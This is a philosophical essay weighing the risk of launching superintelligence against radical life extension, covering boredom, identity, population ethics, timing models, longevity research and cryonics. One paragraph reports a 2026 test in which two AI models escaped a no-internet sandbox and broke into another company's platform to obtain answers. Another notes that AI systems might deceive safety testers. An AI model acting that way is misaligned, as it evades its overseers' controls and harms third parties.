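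The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes how someone could get bored without running out of things to do. He imagines a person who has done so much mathematics that she can look at an unsolved problem and feel no wish to solve it. That could happen after a few centuries, or a few decades. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think 300 years is too short for everyone to lose interest in life, though they allow that the claim is more interesting for a life of millennia. A life of 1,400 years falls between those lengths, and nobody has any evidence about whether people would lose interest in one.

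Curing diseases is a poor example of how people might spend the extra centuries, because if superintelligence could cure everything, nobody would need to look for cures. Friendship and music are better examples, because people can enjoy them without being the first to do anything.

Tsuruta notes in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* that the heroine of Čapek's play thinks people can bear life for 100 to 130 years. Even if she was right about everyone, near-immortality could justify a high risk of extinction. If people aged 30 lived at Bostrom's low mortality rate until 130 and then chose to die, they could expect about 97 more years instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be 59%. If they chose to die at 330 instead, it would be 85%.

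A. G. Gorman defends a weaker conclusion than Williams's, that some people with an unusual psychology might enjoy living for ever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a strong reason to refuse a life that one can never leave. But people with near-immortality could still die, and Fischer prefers it to true immortality partly for that reason, according to the notes to the podcast episode *We Should Want Immortality* (2024). Čapek's heroine could end her long life by skipping a dose. If rejuvenation also needed repeating, anyone who had had enough could stop the treatment and grow old. Betting on enjoying the extra centuries would then have little downside, although people would already have run the risk of extinction to get them.

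Excessive caution may be a worse danger than boredom in a very long life. An outing with a one-in-10,000 chance of death shortens expected life by about a day and a half for someone with 40 years left, but by 51 days for someone with 1,400 years left. People who took this difference seriously might give up mountaineering, motorcycles and eventually most journeys, and do little with their long lives.

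### Staying the same person

Forgetting could relieve boredom. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes the suggestion that people might forget having satisfied a desire and so have it again, as someone who has forgotten a novel can enjoy it anew. But forgetting also weakens the connection between the earlier person and the later one, which was Williams's other worry.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that a person must keep a stable set of desires to remain the same person, and ordinary life supports their doubt. A woman of 70 may share hardly any projects with the child she was at 7, yet nobody thinks the child gained nothing by growing up. But the philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that people have less reason to care about a future self whose memories, beliefs and aims have little connection with their own. On his view, a woman who takes the gamble at 30 could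 still be the same person at 930, but at 30 she would have less reason to care about herself at 930 than at 50. This weak connection is a better reason than impatience for giving distant years less weight, and it applies within a life of 1,400 years.

Joy had a more drastic change in mind when he asked whether people who were "downloaded" into machines would still be themselves. Suppose a scanner records every detail of a woman's brain, and a computer then runs a copy that remembers her childhood and answers to her name. If the scan leaves her unharmed, she is still in the clinic and will grow old and die, so the copy is somebody else. It is hard to see how killing her during the scan would make the copy her.

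Derek Parfit, who made cases like this famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that identity matters less than people suppose. He thought it matters more that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to the person now, and a copy would have them. Anyone who agrees could regard uploading as about as good as survival, but someone who disagrees would be risking extinction to gain a very long-lived replacement.

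Medicine that keeps the body young avoids this difficulty because it never produces a second candidate. Doctors would repair one living brain while it kept working. Bostrom imagines curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing lost neurons, but new neurons would not by themselves contain the memories that the old ones had stored. A patient might regain her ability to remember but not the memories she had lost.

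### Fewer children and longer reigns

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired George W. Bush's council on bioethics, argued in a 2001 essay that people live seriously and love deeply partly because their time is short. He asked whether a professional tennis player would enjoy playing 25 percent more games. He also thought that people who want to live on and on are not making room for children, whose arrival reminds parents that they will have to give way.

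Kass's argument about seriousness is stronger against true immortality than against a life of many centuries. People who could still die in an accident could still risk their lives for one another, and they would have more years to lose than anyone does now. But they would have no particular decade by which to marry, finish a book or make up a quarrel, and Kass is surely right that some people need a deadline.

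In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), Hans Jonas argued that the old have to die to make room for the young, who see the world for the first time and ask questions their elders have stopped asking. This social argument for mortality is separate from his rule against staking humanity's existence.

To keep a population of eight billion steady at a mortality rate of 0.07%, people could have only about 5.7 million babies a year, compared with roughly 130 million now. Children under 18 would make up 1.3% of the population instead of nearly 30%. Women could still have two children each on average, but they would spend only a tiny part of their lives raising them. If people went on having 130 million babies a year, the population would reach about 20 billion within a century.

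Death also removes people from power. Stalin, Mao and Franco all ruled until they died. In science, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found in 2019 that after eminent life scientists died early, outsiders published more papers in their fields, and those papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

A defender of long life can answer that societies can renew themselves in other ways. Universities could limit how long anyone runs a laboratory, and voters could limit how long anyone governs. Old people may also resist new ideas partly because their brains have aged, which rejuvenation would fix. These answers work well for professors and elected leaders, but not for dictators, who can ignore term limits.

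Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a general test for objections like these in 2006. Anyone who thinks longer lives would make society worse should say whether shorter ones would make it better and, if not, why the present length is about right. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, and hardly anyone wants to reverse that to get more new ideas. Jonas could have replied that much of the increase came from saving children and that generations kept replacing one another, which near-immortality would nearly stop.

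The social objections show that a society of near-immortals would need strict rules about power and births, and might lose something even with those rules. They don't show that the extra years would be bad for the people living them. Withholding the treatment on these grounds would mean telling a sick woman of eighty that she should die to make room for others.

### The full cup

A more modest view is that it is bad to die before about seventy, but living past that age, while not bad, adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view because it compares life to a cup that is full by then.

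The "fair innings" view in medical ethics sounds similar to the full cup view but concerns fairness between people. Its supporters think that anyone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has missed out on a fair share of life, so patients who haven't reached that age should have priority for scarce treatment. If doctors had one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 25 and 75, both views would favour the younger. But if most people lived to 500, a woman who died at 75 would have had far less than her fair share on the fair innings view, whereas on the full cup view she would already have had most of what life could give her. So only the full cup view implies that near-immortality itself is less valuable. It also implies that the gamble is much worse for the young, who would risk years that count for a great deal to gain years that count for little.

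Bostrom thinks people find the full cup view appealing because they confuse age with what now comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and declining abilities. A healthy woman of ninety with her friends around her and good prospects would have no reason to value the next year less than a woman of thirty does. He adds that even today, the people best placed to judge often reject the view.

His evidence comes from *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998). They asked 414 patients at four American medical centres how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. Although only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, 69% would give up at most one month, and 41% would give up no time at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. On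 average, patients valued the year as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. But 6% would have accepted two weeks or less of good health for the whole year.

The researchers also asked the people who would make decisions for these patients, mostly spouses and adult children, to guess the patients' answers. A fifth of them underestimated how much the patient valued the year by the equivalent of three months or more. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time. This supports Bostrom's claim that outsiders think life in old age is worse than it is.

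However, the patients were comparing two ways of spending the same late part of life. Suppose a man thinks a month after seventy is worth a tenth as much as a month at thirty. If his illness doesn't trouble him much, he will still refuse to swap twelve months with it for nine in good health, because a tenth of twelve is more than a tenth of nine. Tsevat and colleagues measured how much poor health reduced the value of old people's time, not how that time compares with time in youth, which is what the full cup view is about.

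Patients who would give up less time were more likely to want resuscitation, so at least some of them cared about staying alive and not only about their answer to an odd question. But wanting to stay alive is not conclusive evidence that a life is good. *Longevity* (2024), an essay in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, points out that the will to live can outlast most or all of a person's reasons for living, and that even a mortally injured bird struggles to reach safety. The study also excluded patients who were entering a hospice. Its results make it hard to believe that people over eighty generally find their lives worthless, but they don't show whether the eightieth year, or the eight-hundredth, is as good as the thirtieth.

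### What people say they want

The best-known survey of attitudes to longer life is now mainly of historical interest. In spring 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults to imagine treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said they would want the treatments and 56% said they would not, but 68% thought that most other people would. Pew didn't promise that the extra decades would be healthy, so some people may have said no because they expected forty more years of frailty.

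In a 2021 study, Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 American adults whether they would use a treatment that let them live indefinitely. A third said yes, 42% said no and a quarter were unsure. Among young adults, 34% said yes, compared with 24% of the oldest group, which had only 46 people. When Pew asked Americans in 2025 how long they would like to live, the average answer was 91, but this is less relevant because most of them presumably had ordinary ageing in mind.

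These answers are a poor guide to how people would choose if the treatment existed. Many people who at thirty expect to refuse it might want it at eighty, just as Tsevat's patients were less willing to give up years of life than their families predicted. But the answers count against assuming that everyone wants the very long life in Bostrom's model. If only a third of people used the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be about 490 years, and the break-even risk would be 92%. The two-thirds who didn't want the extra years would face that risk too.

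### What a later year is worth

Consider a woman who will live another 40 years without the technology and another 1,400 if it works. Suppose she values the first 40 years fully and each of the remaining 1,360 at some fraction *w* of an ordinary year. A successful launch is then worth 40 + 1,360*w* ordinary years to her, so her break-even risk is

1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360*w*).

| Value of each later year | Break-even risk |
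|---|---|
| The same as an ordinary year | 97% |
| Half | 94% |
| A tenth | 77% |
| A hundredth | 25% |
| A thousandth | 3% |
| Nothing | 0% |

If the value of the later years instead halved every 20 years, all 1,360 together would be worth about 29 ordinary years, and her break-even risk would be 42%. She can therefore seriously doubt that year 900 would be worth much and still accept a large risk. If every youthful year after the first 40 had the same fixed value, each would have to be worth less to her than about 29 hours of her current life for her to refuse a 10% risk.

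## Would it be better to wait, or to lengthen life by safer means?

A patient who needs a dangerous operation can have it today, refuse it for good, or wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting, and their results support much less haste than the 97% figure suggests.

### What a year's delay costs

Every day 170,000 people die, which adds up to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a one-year delay saves lives on average only when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

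Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%, and a year of safety research would cut it by a tenth, to 18%. Waiting that year would save about 160 million lives, while 62 million people would die in the meantime. If the risk were only 5%, the same research would lower it by half a percentage point and save about 41 million lives, fewer than would die during the wait.

Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill children. Counting every death equally is still fair if the technology works, because a rejuvenated 80-year-old woman would have as many years ahead of her as a child. But it is much less fair if the technology takes decades to arrive, because she would die before then.

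### The timing rule

Bostrom assumes that people can launch superintelligence whenever they like and that safety work lowers the risk by the same proportion each year. As before, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the annual mortality rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the annual rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The rate of safety progress, *r*, is continuous, so a risk that falls by 10% a year has an *r* of about 0.105.

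If the risk is now *p*, another year of work lowers it by about *r* × *p*. The cost of waiting is the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded, which is *m*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *p*). But she also gets to live through the year, which is worth 1/1,400 of the life on offer, or *m*<sub>1</sub>. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

*r* × *p* > *m*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *p*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>,

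which rearranges to

*p* > (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

With progress of 10% a year, the right-hand side is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. About a fifth of the people in the model die during the wait, but average life expectancy is still 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

Waiting too long does less harm than one might expect. If people waited 20 years, the risk would fall to 6% and life expectancy would be about 810 years. They would have to wait roughly 28 years to do as badly as by launching at once.

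The next table shows how the answer depends on the speed of safety work when the risk starts at 50%. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the risks at launch follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because people die faster than the danger shrinks. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 69%. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting ten years or more is not worthwhile at any speed of progress.

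On these figures, someone who puts the risk at 10% should launch at once unless safety work can cut it by about a fifth every year. But that conclusion depends on the model's inflated mortality rate of 2.5%. The rule uses only the mortality rate at the time of the decision, so the real rate of 0.75% can replace it. People should then wait until the risk falls to about 6%, which takes about 20 years from a starting risk of 50% and nearly five from 10%. The mortality rate would rise as today's population aged, so the longer wait should be somewhat under 20 years. Even so, Bostrom's simplification makes launching early look considerably better than it is.

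Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner, has a rule of the same form but counts only humanity's survival. It replaces each person's chance of dying with the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than superintelligence. Under this rule, if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% and safety improves by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the risk from superintelligence is about 1%. The wait is shorter when the aim is to benefit individual people, because they die much sooner than humanity is likely to.

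### Impatience, pauses and tests

Discounting the future makes the best wait longer in the basic model. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait for a 50% risk rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the distant centuries of life that a launch could bring count for less. The effect can reverse if superintelligence also makes life much better, since people who discount the future want the better life soon. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after a launch, the best wait is 6.7 years, and adding Bostrom's medium level of risk aversion raises it to 8.4.

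A better life after a successful launch gives people a reason to launch sooner, but it also means they lose more if the launch fails. Even if that life were infinitely good, they should still wait about three and a half years, until the risk had fallen to 34%.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk would nearly halve in the first sixteen months. In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

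Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If superintelligence would normally take another ten years to build, and the risk would fall from 20% by 5% a year over that time, his model favours building it immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years. In the model, the only downside of hurrying is the safety work that people skip. A rushed project might also make more mistakes, which the model doesn't account for.

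The result depends mostly on the 70% and 25% figures, which are assumptions. Studying a finished system is also safe only if the system stays contained. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access during a test found a way to get online and broke into another company's platform to get the answers. A more capable system could do far more harm during the months set aside for making it safe.

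Bostrom's last timing model adds safety tests. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, each equally likely, and researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is therefore to launch after good results and hold back after bad ones, rather than on a fixed date.

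In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. But both scenarios assume that systems don't deceive their testers. If a system could do so, as Häggström fears, acting on a passed test could be worse than having no test.

### If ordinary medicine came first

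All these waits are fairly short because people are dying in the meantime. Suppose ordinary medicine could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 400 before anyone launched superintelligence. The mortality rate *m*<sub>0</sub> would fall to 0.25%, and by the same rule people should wait until the risk was below 2%. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, that would take about 32 years.

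Much smaller gains also matter. The figures below come from changing *m*<sub>0</sub> in Bostrom's rule, with nothing else altered.

| Remaining life expectancy without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 years | 13 years | 13% |
| 100 years | 17 years | 8% |
| 200 years | 24 years | 4% |
| 400 years | 32 years | 1.7% |

Bostrom makes the same point. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, even if the treatment did not exist yet. Most people would live to see the launch, and the wait would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

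Several things could shorten the 32-year wait. It assumes that safety work keeps cutting the risk by 10% a year for three decades, which is optimistic. If humanity also faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and superintelligence would remove it, the wait would be 28 years. Impatience for a better life has a larger effect. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after a launch, the wait is about 13 years, still twice as long as without the medicine, and the risk at launch is 12%.

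Longer lives would weaken the case for launching soon more than the case for launching at all. Even if safety research made no progress, people with 400 years left would gain on average from launching at any risk of extinction below 71%, because success would give them 1,400 years, three and a half times as long. But they could first spend decades finding out whether progress was possible.

DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, complained that Bostrom never considers how likely medicine is to lengthen life without superintelligence. Bostrom runs eight scenarios for safety research, but he treats this possibility as a side case and gives it no probability. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it had been slow so far, and he offered no number. The complaint is fair, because a reader who takes the main tables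 at face value is in effect assuming that the probability is zero.

### What researchers have shown

Curing diseases one at a time would not produce a life expectancy of 400 years, which would require slowing or reversing ageing itself. An adult's chance of dying in a given year roughly doubles every eight years. Halving that chance at every age would therefore add only about eight years of life. Even cutting it by 90% would add only about 27 years, because a little more than three doublings would bring it back to its original level. Under the timing rule, those 27 years would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to about 14.

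Researchers have already lengthened animals' lives to some extent. The essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) describes how silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan, and how research on ageing has grown rapidly over the past decade. But a worm lives only a few weeks, and people already live far longer than most animals their size, so a similar change might lengthen human life much less.

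The boldest approach now in human trials is partial reprogramming. In 2006, the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. If all of a body's cells did that, the body would stop working, so researchers try to switch on some of the genes just long enough to restore a cell's youthful features without changing what kind of cell it is. In 2020, David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard reported that three of the genes, without the one most closely linked to cancer, had regrown damaged optic nerves in mice and restored lost vision.

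In June 2026, Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, announced that it had treated its first patient. The trial will include up to 12 people with glaucoma and a related condition (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). A virus carries the three genes into cells at the back of the eye, where they work only while the patient takes an antibiotic. Researchers fear that the treatment could make some cells cancerous, and the eye is a relatively safe place to test for that. The company's chief scientific officer said it was not looking at whole-body rejuvenation "at this point in time".

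By October, three participants had tolerated the lowest dose well, with hints of better vision, according to The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026). Three people are too few to show that the treatment works, and success would show only that it helps one kind of nerve cell. Even Griffin, an enthusiast, calls the theory behind it unproven in people in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (2026).

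Others doubt that the method could ever rejuvenate a whole person. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), whose authors include an expert in cancer cell biology, argues that the body is too interconnected for anyone to hold back ageing without serious side effects. Their scepticism is informed, but the mouse results are real, and nobody has yet run the human experiments that would settle the question.

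AI has already helped produce at least one drug relevant to ageing. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease, and the protein it acts on. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins, gave younger readings in a trial of the drug. Researchers need such clocks because they can't wait a century to see whether a drug lets people live to 150. But the disease itself may raise a clock's reading, so treating it could lower the reading without slowing ageing. Nobody has yet separated the two effects for rentosertib.

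### The demographic case, and the forecasts

Death records give little reason to expect much longer lives soon. In 2024, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries with the longest-lived populations. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men would reach 100 this century unless someone found a way to slow ageing. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* (2022) reports that life expectancy in the United States rose from about 45 years in 1900 to over 77, but that on the recent trend it could take more than 200 years to reach 100.

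The last part of Olshansky's conclusion matters because death records can only show what happens when doctors treat the diseases of old age and leave ageing alone. They can't show what a treatment for ageing would do, since nobody has had one. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, makes this argument about the record age of 122, which some demographers regard as a natural limit. He writes that drugs and genetic changes that slow ageing in animals also raise their maximum lifespan. The trend in death records is strong evidence against gradual progress to near-immortality, but it provides little evidence about whether a breakthrough is possible.

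The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued that a complete cure for ageing wouldn't be needed at first. A treatment that gave people another 20 or 30 years would keep many of them alive until a better one arrived, and if remaining life expectancy rose by more than a year every year, they could stay ahead of ageing indefinitely. He called this "escape velocity". By comparison, American life expectancy has risen by about a quarter of a year per year since 1900. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) disputed Sinclair's suggestion, made in a radio debate, that medicine could increase human lifespan by only perhaps 30%. Sinclair's later work on reprogramming is more ambitious, but human lifespans haven't begun to rise as fast as de Grey hoped.

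The heads of AI companies expect much faster progress. In August 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts protein structures, said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so. Both know the technology well, but their companies also sell it. Neither has shown that ageing can be stopped, and curing most diseases would achieve much less than that.

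If AI well below superintelligence could find the treatments, people could have much of the benefit without gambling on superintelligence, and Amodei's forecast would be a reason to wait. Bostrom accepts that narrower AI might bring such a breakthrough, but he doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new medicines have to pass long trials and then reach billions of people. The same delays would slow a superintelligence's medicines, although in his models mortality drops on the day superintelligence is launched.

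No existing result shows whether narrower AI would be enough. Predicting a protein's shape is a well-defined problem with plenty of data, whereas ageing involves many processes in every organ. Understanding it might take something close to the general ability that makes superintelligence dangerous. An AI that was very good at biology would probably still be safer than superintelligence, but it could help someone design the kind of plague that Joy feared.

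### Cryonics as a way to wait

In cryonics, technicians preserve a person's body or brain at a very low temperature soon after death, hoping that later medicine can revive the person. If this worked, people who died before a launch might still benefit from the launch, and fewer lives would be lost by waiting. DaystarEld pointed out that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention cryonics.

Nobody has revived a preserved person. When researchers who favour brain preservation surveyed neuroscientists, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors in another survey typically gave a 25% chance that a well-preserved patient could ever be revived. These are opinions about a technology that doesn't exist, and they assume good preservation, which people who die suddenly or far from help would not get.

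If everyone who died during the wait were preserved and had even a 25% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait for a 50% risk would rise from 9.4 years to about 12. Bostrom replied that there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods preserve people well enough, and that this may have been true for decades. But hardly anyone has signed up, and he thinks the social obstacles are formidable, partly because people would wake up cut off from the lives they had known.

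Preserved people would also still be at risk from superintelligence, because if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to revive them. They would therefore have as much reason as the living to want the risk as low as possible before a launch. They could also wait longer for it to fall, provided that somebody kept them preserved.

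## What is lost if no one comes after us?

If nobody finds a way to stop ageing, almost all of the roughly eight billion people now alive will die within about a century, many of them painfully or early. Yet few people would call that the end of the world. If a failed launch of superintelligence killed the same people tomorrow, most people would think it far worse, and not only because the victims would lose more years. Mogensen suggests in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference is that people who die in the ordinary way leave others behind. Philosophers disagree about why that matters, and their answers affect how much risk near-immortality could justify.

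### Two wars

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most of them to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With today's population, the first war would leave 80 million survivors, about as many people as were alive 3,000 years ago, and their descendants could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so nearly all of civilisation's possible history is still ahead.

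In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public to make a similar comparison, but with a catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of 99%. Fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that the last step, to extinction, was the biggest. More agreed when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and a clear majority did when asked to suppose that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future. Perhaps many people who disagree with Parfit are thinking about the deaths and not about the future that would be lost.

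Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Utilitarians would regret losing the happiness that later people would have enjoyed. The other group, who care little about total happiness but greatly value science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret losing future achievements. Parfit's own example was non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. This second group's reason doesn't depend on the future containing enormous numbers of people, only enough to continue the work.

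In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls positions like Parfit's "further-loss views". On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves, and on pro-extinctionist views it would in some way be an improvement. Bostrom's 97% calculation assumes an equivalence view.

### The price of a second

Bostrom's best-known earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts from the opposite assumption. It estimates how many people could live if humanity spread beyond the Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around each, there would be 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, with a new set every century. Each second that humanity delays settling the supercluster would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers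 powered by the stars could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even for a utilitarian. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and ten million years is only 1% of one billion. The "waste" in his title is what is lost through delay, but according to the forum reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase for what is lost through extinction.

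In the last section of the paper, he asked what would follow from a person-affecting view. If nobody then alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He considered that a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that medicine would advance fast enough for some of them to benefit, perhaps by living for billions of subjective years. They would then have a great deal to gain from faster progress as well as from safety. Someone who held a person-affecting view would therefore have to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe killing everyone.

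The 2026 paper quantifies that choice, using 1,400 years instead of billions. In a note, Bostrom cites the 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view. The two papers are therefore consistent, but someone who reads only the later one sees the side of his argument more favourable to haste.

### Now or never, now or later

The 2003 conclusion assumes that people who wait will still get the technology eventually. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, even someone who gives full weight to later generations can accept a very high risk of extinction.

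To see why, we can apply Bostrom's now-or-never formula to humanity as a whole. If humanity faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as war and engineered plagues, it could expect to last 1,000 years. If a safe superintelligence would cut that risk to 0.001% a year, humanity could expect to last 100,000 years, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 1,000/100,000, or 99%. Settling space could matter even more. On Bostrom's lower estimate, if humanity never left the Earth and numbered ten billion, its population would be one ten-trillionth of what it could have been. By his definition, a refusal that permanently deprived humanity of so much of its potential could itself be an existential catastrophe.

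Near-immortality contributes little to this argument because, as in Jones's model, longer lives add nothing overall if the population stays the same size. An impersonal case for the gamble must therefore rest on greater safety, better lives or more people. If superintelligence would bring none of these, and humanity would otherwise last a million years, longer lives would not justify any risk.

The answer changes if people can wait for the technology. A 100-year delay takes up 0.01% of a million-year future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. Even this overstates the loss, because people would still be living during those 100 years, and most of them would presumably be glad to be alive.

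Besides losing time, humanity might not survive the wait, or nobody might be willing to launch at the end of it. Bostrom worries that a pause could turn into a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. People might find the launch daunting and keep putting it off a little longer. Or the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

The table shows how far the extinction risk from launching would have to fall for humanity to be better off waiting a century, if launching today carried a 20% risk. The figures are based on the assumptions that a successful launch would end all other extinction risks and that never launching would mean losing nearly everything.

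| Dangers during a 100-year wait | The risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|
| None, apart from lost time | 19.99% |
| 1% risk of extinction from other causes | 19.2% |
| 10% risk of extinction from other causes | 11% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that survivors never launch | 1.2% |
| 20% risk of extinction from other causes | No reduction is enough |

Someone who holds the impersonal view therefore has reason to be patient about superintelligence only if humanity is fairly safe without it and would not give up on it altogether.

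If both conditions hold, a long wait would greatly benefit humanity but be terrible for people now alive. Suppose waiting a century would cut the risk from 20% to 1%, with no other dangers in the meantime. Each person now alive would give up the 1,080 extra years that an immediate launch offers on average at a 20% risk. Humanity's chance of a million-year future would rise by 19 percentage points, adding 190,000 expected years for a population of today's size. People who consider only those now alive will want to launch within years or decades, but those who also consider future generations could wait for centuries.

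### Can anyone be wronged by not being born?

Many unselfish people share the idea behind caring only about the living. A couple who decide not to have a child have not wronged that child, because the child never exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that people should favour making existing people happier but be neutral about creating new happy people. On this view, extinction could prevent trillions of births without wronging anyone who would have been born.

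The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he expects these will eventually favour ending the species.

The best-known difficulty for the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem, which arises because people's choices affect who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands. The same people would have been born if he had done his job, so he has plainly harmed them.

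In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers a society that chooses a risky energy policy. The policy changes where people live and whom they meet, and after a few generations no one alive would have existed without it. If buried waste then kills thousands of them, the policy has still been worse for no one, because the victims would never have been born without it. Parfit was sure there must be a moral objection to the policy, but he could not find a principle that explained it without absurd results elsewhere. He even thought it would be better if the people deciding on nuclear energy didn't hear about the problem. In a later talk, he defended what he called the No-Difference View, on which such effects are just as bad as they would be if they made particular people worse off.

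A launch of superintelligence would also change who is born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that almost any action with a large effect on the future does so, because it changes which sperm fertilise which eggs. In practice, a person-affecting view therefore covers hardly anyone not yet conceived. Suppose one launch would leave later generations free and flourishing, and another would leave them poor and powerless but still glad to be alive. If people now alive do equally well in both cases, a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to prefer the first. This is harder to accept than indifference to extinction, because these later people would exist and have to live with the result.

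Lives of misery are also a problem for this view. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony, even though refusing to create the child benefits nobody. If the prospect of a terrible life is a reason against creating someone, it is hard to explain why the prospect of a good life is not a reason to create them.

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) examines a further objection, raised by the philosopher John Broome. If adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, then a world containing only Ann, whose life has a value of 10, does not become worse when Ben is added with a life worth 5. But a world with Ann at 9 and Ben at 8 is better than one with Ann at 10 and Ben at 5, so it can't be worse than Ann alone at 10, even though Ann has lost something and Ben's existence was supposed to be neutral. Broome called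 this kind of neutrality greedy because adding people can cancel out a harm to those already there, which is awkward for a view whose appeal is that it puts existing people first.

The impersonal view has difficulties too. If what matters is total happiness, a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a much smaller one that flourishes. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Jones's planner came close to that conclusion by accepting a 91% risk of extinction at a low discount rate, largely to get a bigger population.

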